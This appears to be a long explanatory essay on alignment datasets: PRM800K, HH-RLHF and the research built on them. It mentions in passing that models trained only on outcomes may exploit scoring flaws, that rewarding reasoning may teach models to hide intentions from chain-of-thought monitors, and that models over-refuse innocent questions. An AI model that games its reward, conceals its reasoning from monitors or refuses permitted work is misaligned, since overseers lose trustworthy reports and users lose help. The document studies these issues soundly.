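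The PRM had given the whole solution a score of about 0.011, or roughly a 1% chance that every step was right, so this was hardly a convincing mistake. The researchers sometimes took a fixed number of solutions from every problem and sometimes took the highest-scoring ones across the whole dataset. Under the first rule, labellers would have received the highest-scoring wrong solutions to a problem even if those scores were low, which may be why this one was selected. The labeller spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on it.

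### What the step labels bought

For the main test, the generator produced up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had held out of PRM800K. The other 4,500 problems in the official test set had gone into the training data. Lightman and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing one solution per problem. The PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the ORM for 72.4%. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model, reached 69.6%.

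The PRM solved 391 of the 500 problems, the ORM 362 and majority voting 348. Despite its training, the ORM solved only 14 more problems than majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem. A larger pool contains more rare correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that might fool a reward model, so it helps most when the reward model is reliable. The PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. Lightman gave the example of a trigonometry problem with a lot of algebra, where the PRM finds the one correct solution among 99 that contain a mistake.

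The researchers repeated the test on questions from recent American school exams, which came out after OpenAI had assembled the pretraining data. They sampled 100 solutions per question. The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but the numbers in its results add up to 234.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
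| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on every test, including those in two sciences for which it had no step labels. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the competition problems. On the AP exams, the PRM's lead over majority voting is therefore a better measure of how well it handled new material than its lead over the ORM.

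### A fairer comparison

The gap between 78.2% and 72.4% doesn't by itself show whether step labels are better than answer checks, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set contained 100 randomly sampled solutions to each problem and was about ten times the size of the PRM's. The PRM's set contained many instructive wrong solutions, chosen over ten rounds of active learning. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have caused a different problem, because nearly all of them end in a wrong answer. OpenAI tried balancing the PRM800K solutions with randomly sampled ones, but the ORM did not improve.

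A second difficulty was false positives, which are solutions that pass an answer check despite bad reasoning. They may have limited the ORM's performance, and they are probably more common in MATH than they would be in many other fields.

For a controlled experiment, Lightman and colleagues moved to small models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less computing, with the large PRM standing in for the human labellers. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. On exactly the same solutions, they trained three series of small reward models:

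- a PRM, using the large PRM's judgement of each step;
- an ORM, using the large PRM's judgement of the whole solution;
- an ORM, using the usual check of the final answer.

The first series did best at every training set size when the reward models chose from 500 solutions, and the second clearly beat the third. These results split the original gap into two parts. Some of it came from false positives, which the large PRM could recognise but the answer check couldn't. The rest came from labels that showed where a solution failed. Such labels matter most on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere and an ORM learns little from one more "wrong" label. Lightman thought a lot more data might close this second part of the gap.

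The experiment handles the problem of unequal data well, but all its step labels came from a model, which is likely to be more consistent than a group of graduate students. The direction of the result probably carries over to human labels, though its size may differ.

The same experiment helps to explain why Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found so little difference between process and outcome supervision. In the small-model results, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision does better than outcome supervision as the number of labels grows. With 1,560 labelled solutions, the DeepMind team may have had too few labels to see much difference. They had also noticed that their ORM's scores agreed better with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. On simple problems, an ORM may learn much of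 what a PRM learns.

Lightman and colleagues also tested active learning with small models. They trained a selector on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. From these they built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the remainder. By comparing the slopes of the performance curves, they estimated that one label chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions. That is a large saving for OpenAI, which paid doctoral students by the solution, though in the talk Lightman described the improvement as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

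However, this selector stayed fixed, whereas OpenAI had retrained its PRM between the ten generations of the real collection. When the researchers tried retraining the selector too, the process became unstable, they couldn't find out why, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but had no concrete evidence for it. The 2.6 figure therefore supports choosing convincing mistakes, but doesn't show whether the repeated retraining behind PRM800K was worthwhile.

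### The alignment argument

OpenAI presented process supervision as a safety method as well as a way to make models better at mathematics. It argued that outcome supervision, which rewards only results, will encourage a model to reason badly or exploit a flaw in the scoring if doing so earns a high score. Process supervision rewards the reasoning directly, so the model should learn to reason in ways that people have approved and can follow.

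Safety methods sometimes make a model less capable, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. A company under pressure to release the strongest model might reject such methods. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because the safer method also solved more problems. If so, companies would adopt it out of self-interest.

The experiments support only part of this. The reward models only selected from finished solutions, so the results show that step labels make reward models better at evaluating mathematics. They don't show whether a model trained against such a reward model would reason more honestly or just learn to write steps that score well. A reader on the forum LessWrong made a similar objection under a post with the same title as the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, arguing that the experiments are about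 capabilities and relate to safety only by analogy.

The DeepMind experiments come closer to testing the claim, because Uesato and colleagues trained models against both kinds of reward model and had people check the reasoning. Starting from a model that had already learned from human-written solutions, they found faulty steps in 3.8% of correct answers after training against a PRM and 3.4% after training against an ORM. These error rates are noisy, so the two results are best treated as equal, and they give little support to the idea that sound reasoning requires a PRM, at least on easy problems.

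In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI claimed a negative alignment tax "at least in the math domain" and said that nobody knew how far the results would generalise. Mathematics suits step-by-step labelling because experts can usually agree that a step is wrong, whereas it is much less clear what a −1 label would mean for a step in a plan for running a business.

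The safety argument for process supervision became more complicated once companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. If such a model writes down its actual reasoning, people can read it for signs of bad intentions, but rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach the model to hide them. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor that reasoning. Sixteen months earlier, it had recommended supervising reasoning to make models safer. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because marking algebra as correct is not quite the same as marking reasoning for obeying a policy, but the later one does show OpenAI treating unsupervised reasoning as useful for safety. Korbak,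 Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that process supervision might make a model's stated reasoning less faithful, but might also make the model reason more safely.

### What OpenAI released

Outsiders received a good deal more than the 800,000 labels. The repository contains:

- the full, unfiltered labels from both phases, including the quality-control questions;
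- the instructions to labellers for each phase;
- the lists of training and test problems;
- the program that grades final answers;
- the solutions from the main experiment, up to 1,860 for each test problem, with their reward-model scores and the code to evaluate them.

Each record also includes an anonymous labeller number, the date, the time spent and the reason the labeller stopped (an error, a finished solution, a broken problem or giving up). Researchers can use these to look for careless labellers or see which problems took longest. The preference pairs in the HH data don't allow either analysis. The grader is useful on its own because it is difficult to decide whether two mathematical expressions are the same answer. OpenAI made it conservative and warned that it sometimes rejects correct answers and might occasionally accept wrong ones.

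The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the repository under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. As of September 2024, OpenAI had not updated the repository since 1 June 2023, the day after the announcement.

OpenAI did not release the generator, the PRM or the ORM. Outsiders can use the scored solutions to recalculate the published results, see how they change with fewer samples, or test a new rule for combining the scores with majority voting. But to score a new solution, they have to train their own PRM on a different base model, using labels that describe GPT-4's mistakes.

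## Three views of what the releases did for outside research

OpenAI and Anthropic both published human judgements but did not release the models they had trained on them. Whether that was generous or inadequate depends on what outside researchers needed. If they needed data, they got a lot of it. If they needed variety, a free dataset from a well-known lab may have made the shortage worse. Or they may have needed a current model, people judging its answers, and a full account of how the lab uses those judgements, none of which a dataset can provide.

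The three views are the *public-good view*, the *lock-in view* and the *open-pipeline view*. They are not mutually exclusive, and Bai and colleagues' paper on the HH data contains premises for all three.

### The public-good view

The researchers who published the data defend the releases roughly as follows.

1. Making advanced AI safe will take a large community of researchers who can test ideas on real systems.
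2. Most of them can't afford to collect human judgements on that scale.
3. A dataset costs almost nothing to copy, and one group's use of it leaves just as much for the next.
4. People who share data can check and compare one another's results.

A lab that has already paid for the data should therefore publish them.

Bai and colleagues believed that only a community with deep expertise and the ability to run experiments could deal convincingly with safety failures. They also worried that alignment data could become one of the "commercial moats" that protect companies from competitors, which might benefit each company while making AI as a whole less safe. They expected some companies to cite user privacy as a reason not to share this data, since it can come from customers' conversations. They proposed a "safety commons" of openly shared data.

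Ganguli and colleagues added that even people with the technical skill to collect red-team data may not have the money. They tied the release to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They also argued that a habit of publishing is easier to establish early, because more capable models may produce worse outputs under attack, which would give companies more reason to hide what they find.

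Lightman and colleagues left three things for outside researchers to study. They had not trained their generator against the process reward model (PRM), although they called this a natural next step. They also didn't know how many different problems a PRM needs to learn from, or whether process supervision works outside mathematics. A group with the PRM800K labels could start on the first two without hiring labelers.

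People who didn't make the data also support the premise about comparison. If two groups each invent a training method and collect their own preference pairs, and one gets a better assistant, nobody can tell whether the method or the data made the difference. If both use the same pairs, the data can't explain it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a fixed dataset can greatly simplify developing and evaluating methods. *UniARM* (2026) credits HH-RLHF with a "foundational role" in standardising how researchers evaluate RLHF, and the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026) still lists it first among well-known preference datasets.

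In practice, the comparisons are less exact than this suggests. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls HH-RLHF a standard benchmark but trains on only 70,781 of its 160,800 pairs. The only filter the paper mentions is for length. But its 34,873 helpful pairs are about 80% of the base round, and its 35,908 harmless pairs are 84% of the harmlessness data, so it probably also left out both later rounds of helpfulness data, which contain the better responses. A paper that trained on all the pairs could also report results "on HH-RLHF", but the two papers' results wouldn't be comparable.

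The claim that alignment data can do no harm is weaker still. Bai and colleagues, who make this claim, also warn that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. Researchers had already done something similar by accident when a bug reversed the reward for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it learned to write fluent text with a negative tone. But the public-good view still holds if the benefits of release outweigh the harm, which is how Ganguli and colleagues justified their decision to release their data.

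### The lock-in view

Critics can accept that the releases saved people money, but they worry that convenient datasets go unquestioned. A doctoral student testing a new training method can download HH-RLHF in minutes, and reviewers will recognise it. She has no particular reason to ask what Anthropic's workers counted as harm, who they were, or what a choice between two bad answers means. After enough papers like hers, the choices that one company made for one experiment look like features of alignment itself.

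Chehbouni and colleagues make this argument most fully in their audit. By their count, more than 1,000 papers had cited Bai and colleagues' work, and people had trained more than 200 models on the dataset. They trace the problems to three things that spread with the dataset.

Earlier researchers had separate methods for stereotypes, toxic language and leaks of private information. The HH data defined harm to include all of these, along with theft and tasteless pranks, a grouping the audit calls a "safety bundle". A remedy that suits one problem may then do damage elsewhere. A single harmlessness score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses any request containing the word "killing", which is annoying, from one that refuses requests because they mention an ethnic or religious group, which treats people unequally.

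The preference pairs also create an "illusion of choice", because a "chosen" response may be only the less harmful of two bad ones. The audit found many such pairs, and someone who downloads the file can easily forget that "chosen" is only a relative label.

Bai and colleagues attributed part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to how they had collected the data. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite that work and concluded that this qualification had been lost, so the trade-off was treated as an inevitable consequence of making models safe.

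Both sides agree that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict to some degree. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that a purely helpful model would explain how to kill someone and a harmless one wouldn't. Bai and colleagues expected the tension to persist, though they found that it shrank as reward models grew. The two sides disagree about how much of the observed conflict comes from the data. A model that refuses an innocent question because it contains the word "Muslim" is less helpful without making anyone safer. Calling that a trade-off discourages people from looking for the cause in the training data, which seems to be the critics' best point.

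Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from the technical side. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for continuing to refine its algorithms while assuming that the labels show what people really want. They read a sample of the HH data and found several reasons to doubt this, including the lack of a "both are bad" option. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) offers a cleaned version of HH-RLHF and urges alignment researchers to pay more attention to reward models and data quality. *Hummer* (2024) attributes conflicting objectives to the preference dataset itself and proposes a way to measure the conflict. It also introduces a new dataset built with feedback from AI models such as GPT-4, so the data is still influenced by a company, though a different one.

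The lock-in view is weakest on causation. OpenAI's InstructGPT used human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning before Anthropic published anything from HH-RLHF, so the field might well have settled on that method without it. The division into helpful and harmless is more likely to have had a lasting influence. Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT's training did not include harmlessness, and according to the audit, HH-RLHF was the first open dataset to turn helpfulness and harmlessness into labels.

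### The open-pipeline view

Lambert is the most persistent advocate of releasing more than a data file. Until recently he headed post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), according to his MATS profile, *Nathan Lambert*, and he now runs Trillium Labs. *Post-training* is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text, including RLHF.

Lambert argues that preference data become less useful as a model improves, because its mistakes change. If an early assistant often invents web addresses, comparisons that penalise invented addresses are valuable until it stops inventing them. After that they teach it very little, and its new mistakes have no labels. Lambert therefore wants on-policy data, and warns that data a team can't use promptly tend to become outdated. Labels may also become outdated even if the model stays the same. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert points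 out that people's preferences shift over time and with the way a question is framed, which is awkward for a field that likes to "collect a label, train on it later repeatedly".

Meta worked on this assumption when it built its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the language model starts producing new kinds of response, so Meta collected new preferences from the latest version before each round of training. Lambert counts 14 stages in Meta's data collection. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that training on a fixed dataset makes a model better at telling the good responses in that dataset from the bad ones, whereas sampling from the current model makes it better at writing good responses. According to *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024),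 training on fixed data can be proved to find the best model only if the data resembles what an ideally aligned model would write. Responses from the earliest assistant in HH-RLHF are unlikely to meet that condition.

Lambert wants more than new comparisons. Developers decide how a model should behave, write instructions for labellers, collect their judgements and train on them. Outsiders normally see only the stated intentions and the finished model, so they can't check whether the labels followed the instructions or whether the model learned the intended behaviour. Lambert calls this the "unaudited gap". Labs rarely publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI published those for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert put a recovered copy online. Unlike most releases, PRM800K includes its labelling instructions with the labels.

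Ai2 (2026) makes the same case with an example. Researchers at the company Goodfire could trace a loss of safety to individual preference pairs because they had Ai2's data, training recipe, evaluations and *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training). Ai2 is promoting its own open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were likewise presenting their own releases as generous.

The obvious difficulty is money. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) says RLHF would ideally keep people in the loop throughout, but usually relies on a fixed dataset because the people cost too much. A complete recipe is of limited use to a group that can't afford to follow it. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach. One of his slides cites a SemiAnalysis estimate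 that post-training and reinforcement learning took 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55% by the end of 2026. He thinks funding can solve this. He also admits in his textbook that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented", so the case for that need rests partly on what successful labs do.

### Where the views meet and where they part

All three views could be largely right. A dataset can save a university group a lot of money, lead it into some bad habits and be out of date three years later. The lock-in view even depends on the openness praised in the public-good view. Chehbouni and colleagues believe theirs was the first external audit of a preference dataset, and they could do it because Anthropic had published the file, including its faults. Anthropic's experience also supports using fresh data, since it kept collecting comparisons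 on new models and got a better assistant from the mixture of old and new data. Bai and colleagues even objected to private companies, which answer to people with a financial interest, deciding behind closed doors what alignment data should contain.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the releases with different alternatives. They look very good compared with no release at all, worse compared with several competing datasets that define harm differently, and meagre compared with the release of an entire training process. Neither company was offering either of the last two. Evidence can still settle a good deal of the disagreement, because the three views lead to different predictions on five questions.

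1. **What did the data make possible?** The public-good view needs research that would have been much harder without the releases. A long list of papers that happened to use them isn't enough.
2. **Are the preference labels sound?** Random mistakes partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. Systematic ones don't, and every model trained on the pairs can inherit them, as the lock-in view predicts.
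3. **Did the step labels keep their value?** PRM800K describes the mistakes of one version of GPT-4. The open-pipeline view predicts that such labels will age quickly, although an ageing dataset can still be useful for testing cheaper ways to produce new ones.
4. **Do results survive data overlap?** OpenAI moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into PRM800K, so anyone who trains on it and then uses the whole test is mostly testing on familiar problems. If overlap like this is common, shared data have made results look comparable when they aren't.
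5. **Could researchers move on, and did they?** Lock-in requires people to have stayed with the old data, definitions or methods when reasonable alternatives existed. If they left as soon as something better appeared, the influence was brief.

The open-pipeline view also depends on whether a released dataset can replace access to a lab's training process. Its supporters need to show discoveries that required checkpoints, recipes or new judgements. If a group with only the public labels and a downloadable model could have made the same discoveries, the supporters are asking labs for more than outsiders need.

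## What research did the releases make possible?

People still download HH-RLHF about 30,000 times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets. The dataset's download counter showed 32,500 for the month in about June 2026. About a month later, Hugging Face's *Datasets* listing showed 30,800, compared with 16,500 for the conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. Downloads were once much higher. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) recorded about 108,000 monthly downloads in August 2024 and 330,000 the month before.

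Download counts can't show how much research depended on the data. Downloads fell by two-thirds in four weeks, which is too fast to reflect researchers losing interest, and automated jobs that fetch the files again on every run probably account for much of the total. It is more informative to ask, for individual projects, what the researchers would have used if Anthropic and OpenAI had published nothing, and whether their results held up on other data.

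### A shared test for training methods

DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, is probably the best-known method that researchers first tested on Anthropic's HH data. It would almost certainly exist without that data, because its derivation needs no dataset and Rafailov and colleagues used the HH data for only one of their three test tasks.

For the dialogue task, the researchers started with Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. They fine-tuned it on the chosen responses in HH, then trained it with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. To test the new model, they used HH conversations with a single exchange and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those Anthropic's workers had chosen. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the workers' choices. It also did at least as well as best-of-128,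 which is too slow for everyday use.

Rafailov and colleagues barely compared their method with ordinary RLHF on the HH data, although that was the comparison that mattered most. They tried a public model that others had trained on the same data with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF), but couldn't find a prompt or setting at which it beat the base Pythia model. They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, which is reasonable but doesn't show that their method beats a well-trained RLHF model.

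The other two tasks gave better evidence. One used OpenAI's older comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. When the models summarized news articles instead, the rates were 36% and 26%. People who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. Summarization was the only task where the researchers checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. In the other task, a model continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive they were. DPO scored higher than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores in training.

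Without Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the DPO paper would have had no dialogue experiment or would have needed another dataset for it, perhaps Stanford's collection of preferences between Reddit answers. Its strongest results did not depend on HH-RLHF. They relied partly on public preference data that OpenAI had released two years earlier.

Other people can repeat the HH experiment within a day to check whether the code works. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) proposes a variant of DPO, and its first step was to rerun the original code on the HH data with the same Pythia model. The fine-tuning took 220 minutes and DPO another 280.

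Although the two papers shared data, a model and code, their headline numbers aren't comparable because they define "win rate" differently. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's own response, while the 2025 paper measured how often the model could tell the chosen response from the rejected one. A model can be good at telling responses apart but poor at writing ones GPT-4 prefers, and the earlier research comparing fixed with freshly sampled data suggests that training on fixed pairs mainly improves the ability to tell them apart.

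Nearly all of this research is about optimisation. DPO trains a model to follow whatever preferences the pairs contain, and it would work just as well on pairs that favoured cruelty. Researchers often treat the HH data simply as a convenient supply of prompts and pairs. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses them with a much newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and scores the results for humour as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, although Anthropic never asked its workers to judge humour.

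In the HH experiment, the DPO model's win rate dipped slightly late in training. Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether this was over-optimisation, an alignment problem in which a model starts to exploit the quirks of its reward. The answer wasn't obvious because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and they left the question to later work.

### An ingredient of Llama 2

Meta used Anthropic's comparisons to help train the reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistants, released in 2023. Anthropic's data made up a small part of the nearly three million comparisons that the *Llama 2* paper lists.

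| Source of the comparisons | Number | Share | Average turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own workers | 1,418,091 | 49% | 3.9 |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 1,038,480 | 36% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 6% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, helpful | 122,387 | 4% | 3.0 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 3% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, harmless | 43,966 | 2% | 3.0 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1% | 1.0 |
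| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | under 1% | 1.0 |

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, citing the finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that the two aims can conflict. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus an equal amount of data drawn from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. It trained the safety model on all of its own safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10% of the mix. That 10% particularly helped the model choose between two safe responses.

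Meta first used public data to train reward models while its own workers were still producing comparisons. It later kept the data because it saw no sign of harm from it. Meta also hoped that the data might help the reward models generalise and make them harder to exploit, but it did not report an experiment in which it removed Anthropic's data.

Meta could easily have replaced the helpful half of Anthropic's data, at least in quantity. The harmless half was harder to replace because it was the only public dataset in the mixture about safety. Anthropic's two halves were also the only public comparisons with conversations longer than one exchange. But Meta was collecting new comparisons every week and ended up with more than 1.4 million. Without Anthropic's data, Meta's safety model would probably have started later or done a little worse, but Llama 2 would very likely still have appeared.

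Meta's tests also reproduced one of Bai and colleagues' findings on different data. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model from the group behind Stanford Human Preferences, agreed with Anthropic's workers on 66.8% of the helpful pairs but only 34.2% of the harmless ones, where guessing would give 50%. On Meta's own safety comparisons it scored 43.8%. So a reward model that has learned to judge helpfulness can do worse than guessing at judging safety, on Meta's pairs as well as Anthropic's. But this conflict isn't inevitable, since Meta's helpfulness model, whose training mixture included some safety data, got 71.0% of Anthropic's harmless pairs and 62.8% of Meta's safety pairs right.

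(Meta counted 166,353 Anthropic pairs in all, more than the 160,800 in the training files. Its total must therefore include some of Anthropic's test pairs, and the accuracy of Meta's own models on Anthropic's data may be slightly flattering.)

### Attack prompts for safety tools

Anthropic's red-team transcripts became useful to tool builders after they had thrown most of each conversation away. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe a model from Meta that labels the messages going into and out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. To train it, they kept only the attacker's first message from each conversation and discarded the assistant's reply and everything after it. One of Meta's own models then wrote new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team labelled every message and response by hand. (The paper calls its source Anthropic's preference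 data about harmlessness but cites the red-team paper. The two releases share conversations, so the difference may not matter much.)

The resulting dataset had 13,997 prompts with responses, three-quarters for training and the rest for testing. The labellers marked 7,228 of the prompts as safe, even though the people who wrote them were trying to cause trouble. Many attacks begin innocently and become harmful later, and Meta's six categories of harm leave out things that Anthropic's workers counted, such as lying.

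Inan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area approaches 1 as a classifier finds more of the unsafe messages with fewer false alarms.

| Test of prompts | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own test set | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
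| ToxicChat (real users' messages) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The large lead in the first row means little, because that test uses Meta's definitions of harm, which the other tools were not built to follow. The other two rows are fairer comparisons. On OpenAI's own data, Llama Guard roughly matched OpenAI's tool, and it scored higher, at 0.872, when the researchers added category descriptions and a few examples to its instructions. It was modestly ahead on ToxicChat. After further training on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, it did about as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Its earlier training on 14,000 relabelled examples therefore helped it classify messages from other sources.

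At Anthropic's rate of about $1.50 a conversation, collecting 14,000 attacks would have cost Meta about $21,000 in wages. Meta could easily have paid that, and it had its own red team. Anthropic's transcripts saved it time and perhaps gave it a wider range of attackers than a small expert team, but Meta still had to supply all the responses and labels. The subjects covered also depended on what Anthropic's workers had chosen to ask about. The finished dataset has 3,915 prompts about planning crimes, 166 about guns and illegal weapons, and only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

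Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Peking University, started *BeaverTails* with over 28,000 opening questions from Anthropic's red-team transcripts and another public collection, SafetyPrompts. They gave the questions to Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant that readily produced harmful answers, and more than 70 workers judged the answers. The larger of the two released versions has 16,851 different questions and 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs. The often-quoted figure of 333,963 is the number of labels, since each pair received more than three on average.

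Ji and colleagues asked workers for more than the single verdict recorded in an HH pair. The workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, which the researchers had adapted partly from Ganguli and colleagues' list. An answer counted as safe only if it passed all 14. The workers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The rude verses about the neighbour's lasagne would rank high for helpfulness, because they are what the user asked for, and low for harmlessness.

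The separate safety label also shows when both responses are unsafe, which is common. Meta used a similar label when it collected safety comparisons for Llama 2, and both responses were unsafe in 35% of them.

### From separate labels to a safety constraint

The same laboratory used these two kinds of judgement in a new training method, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. An ordinary reward model has no score that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. The safety labels provide that threshold by training the cost model to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

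With a meaningful zero, the researchers could treat safety as a limit instead of one more thing to add to the score. Training aims for

the highest average reward, provided that average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the researchers set. To enforce the limit, they used a standard technique, the Lagrangian method, which turns the problem into minimising

−(average reward) + λ × (average cost + d)

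The weight λ changes during training. It rises while the model's responses are too harmful, increasing the penalty for harm, and falls once they are safe enough, shifting the emphasis to helpfulness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight.

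They trained Alpaca-7B in this way for three rounds. The share of test-set responses that their workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points in human comparisons. The gain in helpfulness matters because a model can easily become harmless by refusing everything.

This is a finding about alignment, since it concerns what to ask people and how to combine their answers when two values conflict. It partly addresses the problem that Bai and colleagues described in their own data. The work depended only slightly on Anthropic's release. The prompts in the first round came from Ganguli and colleagues' transcripts and SafetyPrompts. From the second round on, the researchers attacked their own model to find weaknesses that the public prompts had missed, and in every round workers judged new responses from the model in training. Without the transcripts, the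 group could have begun with SafetyPrompts alone or started its own attacks a round earlier.

Safe RLHF's result suggesting that helpfulness and safety are easier to judge separately looks less secure. When Dai and colleagues had workers judge the first round's responses, the workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. In BeaverTails, however, workers who ranked the two qualities separately agreed only 62.4% of the time on helpfulness and 60.9% on harmlessness, about the same as for the overall preference in Safe RLHF. The studies used different sets of responses, so this doesn't refute Safe RLHF's controlled comparison, but the advantage it found for separate judgments is only about as large as the difference between the two studies.

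Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) extended this family of datasets with *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Meta's Llama models generated all the answers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) trains a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF and tests its method on three datasets, including Anthropic's full set of 38,961 attack transcripts. If PKU-SafeRLHF kept some of its predecessors' prompts, the test on Anthropic's transcripts isn't fully independent of the training data.

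*Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (2024) trains a model on 64 BeaverTails examples per category, tests it on BeaverTails prompts, and scores the answers with a classifier also trained on BeaverTails. The paper presents this choice of classifier as a strength, and the classifier was indeed trained on similar material. But a high score may show only that a model has learned one laboratory's idea of safety, applied to questions that came largely from one company's workers.

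### The data as an object of study

Public comparisons also let outsiders examine the link between what people choose and what a reward model learns. Revel and colleagues did this with two reward models from OpenAssistant. The project had trained both on the same preference data but added HH-RLHF for the second, so the differences between them show roughly the effect of adding HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo tagged every response in the 160,800 training pairs for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and tone. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward. Training on the HH data increased the reward for harmlessness and reduced the reward for eloquence. A harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

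Training raised the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human choice from 57% to 74%. On the other 26%, it still scored the response that the worker had rejected higher, even though it had trained on those pairs. On 8% of the pairs, training turned a correct preference into a wrong one. When the researchers rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model often disagreed with people even more. GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model in these disagreements, so some of the mistakes may be in the labels.

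For this experiment, Revel and colleagues needed Anthropic's original pairs and two matching reward models, one trained on those pairs and one not. OpenAssistant supplied both models. The same analysis could have been run on another public dataset, but few others covered harm. The exact percentages describe one small reward model, with 435 million parameters, and may not apply to larger ones.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) better tested whether such results generalize by comparing HH-RLHF with three other preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF. In one experiment, they swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of the pairs. Reward models stayed almost as accurate until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, and this was broadly true of all four datasets.

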